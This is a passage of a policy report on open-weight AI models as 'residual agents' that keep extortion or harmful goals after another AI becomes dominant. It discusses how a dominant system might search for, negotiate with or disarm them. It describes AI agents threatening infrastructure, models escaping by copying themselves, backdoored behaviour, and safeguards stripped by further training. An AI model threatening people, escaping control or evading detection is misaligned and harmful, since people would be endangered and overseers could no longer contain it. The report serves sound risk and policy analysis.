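| **Wants a payment, but may misjudge the system** | A surrogate goal, together with refusal | It can't verify the surrogate |
| **Has set up an attack it can no longer redirect** | Search for it, and perhaps pay once to have it disarmed | Others copy it |
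| **Is acting by mistake** | Keep talking and show it the evidence | There is too little time |
| **Wants the harm itself** | Find and disable it | The search fails |

The system will seldom know which of these it is facing, and agents will pretend to be whichever kind gets the best treatment. An extortionist could claim that it made a mistake and needs computing power to fix it. The safest responses, such as refusing to pay or making a standing offer with fixed terms, therefore don't depend on what the agent says about itself. Paying to have an attack disarmed does depend on that, which is a reason to reserve it for rare cases where the harm would be enormous and the system can check that the danger has gone.

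The order of these measures also matters. Baumann suggests that a target adopt a surrogate goal before trying measures that hurt threateners, so that any punishment for those measures falls on the surrogate. By the same reasoning, a dominant system should offer its amnesty before announcing that it will never pay. Agents that hear the refusal first may lose hope, which would leave them with the least reason to hold back.

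## Does releasing model weights keep such adversaries in play?

A dominant system might persuade one copy of the old model to surrender, but if the model's weights are public, anyone who has them can start another copy. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, developers who publish a model's weights permanently lose the ability to see how people use it, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw it.

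A government can make a company switch off a closed model almost at once. On 12 June 2026, a US export order required Anthropic to stop offering Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

No order could do the same to Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. By March 2026 it had been downloaded 942 million times from Hugging Face, though one user can account for many downloads. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's figures, people have also built more than 170,000 altered versions. A search for one exact file would miss most of these versions.

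### What wears an old model down?

A published model becomes less dangerous over time. The strongest open models need large servers, and somebody has to pay for them, replace broken parts and keep the surrounding software working. The model's knowledge also stops at the end of its training, so an agent that learned the software flaws of 2026 may find nearly all of them fixed by 2030.

Some people argue that software has a finite number of flaws, so AI tools could eventually remove them all. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) discusses this argument and the idea of using AI to rewrite old programs in languages that rule out whole classes of flaw. One such rewrite, of a programming tool called Bun, took less than two weeks. Rescorla is cautious about both ideas because attackers have similar tools and may exploit a flaw before anyone installs the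 repair, and because engineers can't easily review so much new code.

Published security fixes can even help an old model attack computers that haven't installed them. According to *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, the open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after developers had published the fixes but before they had sent them to users. It succeeded for six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. So an agent doesn't need up-to-date knowledge of flaws if it can read about each new fix. But it can use these attacks only until users update, and a dominant system that could update every computer at once would leave it very little time.

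Biological knowledge goes out of date more slowly. A pathogen that can infect people in 2026 will probably still be able to in 2030. Vaccines and treatments can reduce the danger, but manufacturing and distributing them takes time, even if a dominant system designs them quickly.

### Does falling behind make a model harmless?

The capability gap between the old model and the dominant system affects how soon the system finds the old model and how badly the old model does in a negotiation. This gap widens whenever the dominant system improves. But the harm the old model can threaten depends on its absolute capability, meaning what it can do to a waterworks or a hospital, and that doesn't fall when a stronger AI appears.

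Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, gives a rough idea of the difference. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model from the same month, scores 158.2. GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August, so OpenAI's best models were gaining about a point a month. If that pace continued for a year and nobody altered Kimi K2.6, the gap would grow from about 7 points to more than 18.

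In the earlier payment model, the average harm from refusing a demand is (1 − s) × f × H, where s is the chance of interception, f is the chance that the agent follows through, and H is the harm from a successful attack. A wider capability gap should raise s. The agent's absolute capability limits H, though better defences can reduce it. Suppose that H is 1,000 and the agent follows through half the time. If the dominant system raises s from 95% to 99.9%, the average harm falls from 25 to 0.5, and a demand of 10 is no longer worth paying. But if the agent has meanwhile found a way to raise H to 100,000, the average harm is 50, so the agent has twice its original leverage even though it has fallen much further behind.

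### Can old models improve faster than defences?

An agent could raise H because anyone can modify a published model. Rescorla puts the cost of training a model from scratch at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, but further training is relatively cheap. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own coding model.

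Adding tools is even easier, because each tool comes with a description the model can read. A model from 2026 could therefore operate a program from 2030, including one that a much better AI wrote.

The old model's leverage depends on whether these upgrades outpace the defences. If the chance that an attack gets through halves every year while the possible harm grows by 50%, the expected harm falls by 25% a year. If the possible harm triples each year instead, the expected harm rises by 50% a year.

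A dominant system would probably win this race in software, because it could repair programs itself and an agent that trained on a large scale would need hardware that is hard to hide. Its advantage would be smaller against biological and chemical attacks. Rescorla expects most defences against those to be physical, such as restricting ingredients and spotting suspicious orders. These work against both old and new models, but they take longer to put in place than a software update.

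The most dangerous time may therefore be the first few months after a system becomes dominant, when the residual agents would still be fairly recent, many old flaws would still be unfixed, and the search would have only just begun.

Weaker agents could also use new open models to upgrade themselves. An agent whose goals are written in its instructions and memory file can load a stronger model and keep pursuing them. An agent whose goals come from its weights might not want to switch, because the stronger model might not share those goals.

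### How far behind are open models now?

Estimates from 2026 put open models two to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on what the researchers measured. One comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models.

| Published | Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
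| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | 凤凰网, from Hugging Face's figures | A combined ranking | 2 to 5 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran it on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. The simulated networks also had no active defenders.

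For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap in hacking ability narrowed for a while, but it may have stopped narrowing. AISI cautioned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. AISI and its American counterpart later jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

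These estimates are already going out of date. Moonshot and the French company Mistral have published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4. According to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research, though that is little evidence of how well it could attack a waterworks. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) shows that the closed developers Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November.

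The lag between closed and open models is roughly the time between a closed model gaining an ability and anyone being able to download a model that has it too. The gap between a residual agent and a dominant system could be far greater. Models with a given ability also become easier to run. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics processor matched the best AI from a year or less earlier.

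Open models are also cheaper to run, which would matter to an agent that pays its own running costs. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

### Can a safeguard survive publication?

Once a model's weights are published, its developers must rely mostly on what they trained into it, such as refusing harmful requests. As noted earlier, anyone with the weights can cheaply undo that training. In AISI's tests, safeguards did little to restrict recent open models.

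Some open models barely refuse in the first place. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks on offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

Training a model to refuse leaves its dangerous knowledge in place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep that knowledge out from the start by filtering text related to biological weapons from the training data of several models with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, whereas earlier safeguards had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen.

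But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was supplied alongside the question, as a search tool might do. That is a serious weakness against a residual agent, which could have internet access and years to find what was filtered out. Filtering also seems much less suitable for hacking, because a model that can write and repair software already knows much of what is needed to attack it. The models in this study were also far smaller than the strongest open ones.

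Even so, filtering training data has one advantage over refusal training against extortion. Refusal training helps when a person asks the model to do harm, but an agent that pursues its own goals doesn't need a request. Filtering limits the model in both cases because the model lacks the knowledge it would need.

### Could closed models cause the same problem?

A developer that keeps a model's weights secret may still lose control of them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments must make it a priority to protect the weights of the most advanced systems from rogue actors, such as terrorist groups. If thieves had a hypothetical 5% chance each year of stealing a particular model, their chance of succeeding within five years would be 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. A closed model might also escape by copying itself, although no model is known to have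 done so permanently.

Other developers could also build a similar model, and the short lag of open models suggests that they do so within months. American officials accuse Chinese companies of speeding this up through *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. So if one company withholds its weights, it may only delay an equally capable open model, unless other developers hold back too.

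Publishing weights still makes things much easier for an adversary. A thief has to defeat the developer's security and has good reason not to share the weights, which limits the number of copies. Anyone can download an open model without breaking any rules, and thousands of people may keep a copy for innocent reasons. For now, published weights seem by far the most likely origin of a residual agent.

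### What if releases stopped today?

Suppose that all developers stopped publishing weights in December 2026 and that one system became dominant three years later. The newest open models would then be three years old. If open models started 8 points behind the best closed models on Epoch's index, which was the average gap in early 2026, and closed models kept gaining about 12 points a year, the gap would grow to about 44 points. If releases continued with the same lag, it would stay at about 8. The exact figures are unreliable so far ahead, but the gap would be much larger if releases stopped.

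A dominant system would find the three-year-old models much easier to track down and outwit, but they could still do harm. They would have at least the abilities of today's open models, and their owners could have given them further training and better tools. Ending releases now would therefore do little to prevent the kinds of attack that open models can already carry out. It would help most against attacks that require abilities no open model has yet, such as much greater skill at designing biological weapons.

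If releases continued, residual agents would be more capable when one system became dominant, and they could run on smaller machines. But waterworks operators would also have had three more years of dealing with attackers who use good open models. They might have replaced their weakest equipment by then, though they might equally have suffered several disasters first.

A worldwide halt is also hard to imagine. Rescorla thinks restrictions in some countries would hardly stop people who want models for illegal purposes, because capable models are already widely available. If only careful developers observed a halt, the careless ones would continue.

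### Who else gains from open weights?

Extortion by leftover agents is a small part of the debate on open weights, and publishing them has real benefits. Organisations can run an open model on their own machines without sending private data to anyone, adapt it to their needs and rely on it not to change. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, even without a signal. Judging by Hugging Face's figures, open models cost about a tenth as much as the best closed ones for some uses.

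Releasing weights also helps defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because hospitals can't adapt as fast as ransomware gangs, which can change their methods in a week. Papadatos seems right about today's hospitals. Delangue's argument would be stronger if a dominant system could install every new defence at once, but such a system would presumably have better tools than an old open model.

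Outside researchers can also study an open model directly, just as a dominant system could. AISI says that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights. But inspection has limits, because a developer can train a model to misbehave only in rare situations, and Rescorla notes that users have no real way to rule this out. He therefore wants trustworthy developers to publish good open models so that people don't have to depend on suspect ones.

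### Is the power to resist a benefit?

This report has so far treated a weaker agent's power over the dominant system as bad, but someone who fears the dominant system more than the agents would disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with a monopoly on superintelligent AI could reshape the world on its own terms, and that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime impossible to remove. If millions of owners have capable models, perhaps nobody will become dominant, or whoever does will have to treat others with more restraint.

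This worry has some basis. In June, a single government order took Fable 5, a widely used model, away from all its users without warning. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, cites the order as a reason to prefer models that nobody can take away.

It is less clear whether open weights could prevent dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's power to depend on both how capable its AI is and how many AI chips the nation has to run it on. Publishing weights spreads the capability, after a delay of some months, but not the chips. A company with a million chips could run an open model on a scale that no group of hobbyists could match. If AI began improving itself very quickly, even a four-month delay might decide who became dominant. Hendrycks and colleagues put more trust in rival states, which could sabotage each other's attempts at a monopoly, and they also want to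 keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists.

If an AI system did become dominant, threats from open-weight agents would be a poor check on its behaviour. Threats to harm people work best on a system that cares about people, so they would restrain a protective system more than a tyrannical one.

Open weights could also help people resist by letting them use their own models to keep communications private, check official claims and run services that the ruler wanted to shut down. None of this requires holding anybody hostage, so it would be useful against an indifferent ruler too. The best case for spreading AI seems to rest on this kind of independence, but it always carries some risk of extortion because the same weights can be used for both.

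### What have developers and governments decided?

Governments have so far placed few restrictions on open weights. In July 2026, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies signed an open letter warning policymakers against "premature restrictions", which they said could drive users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban that summer and decided against it.

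In August the White House drew up a voluntary review of advanced models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, report that the review would exempt open models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, says the exemption covers open models from American companies and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. For limiting residual agents, the case for testing before release is strongest for open models, because a developer who finds a problem after release can repair or withdraw a closed model but not the copies of an open one that others already hold.

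American politicians have worried more about where open models come from. In August, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open models, most of them Chinese. A congressional report in November warned about dependence on Chinese models and recommended that the United States develop its own open models. According to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, the administration has also considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese AI. It has not restricted Chinese AI companies.

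The Chinese government supports open models as a matter of policy. The Next Web reports that Xi Jinping has backed open weights while stressing human control over AI, and that Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

The leading American developers mostly keep their best models closed. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* attributes their reluctance to publish even older models partly to a fear of distillation. It proposes giving these companies antitrust relief so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable models on a regular schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

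Legal scholars are debating how far a government could go in restricting the release of model weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work only if applied at the right points, because developers lose control once the weights are out. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether American law counts weights as speech, but wants any licensing system to protect free speech anyway.

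None of these proposals was designed with leftover agents in mind. An independent evaluation before release comes closest to addressing the problem, provided that the evaluators look further ahead than usual. They would have to consider what harm a model could do after years of further training and with tools that don't exist yet, and whether defences are likely to improve in time. Defences against hacking may often do so, since owners can eventually repair most software. Publishing a model that could help to design a biological weapon would be much harder to justify, because it might still be able to threaten that harm long after better models had replaced it.
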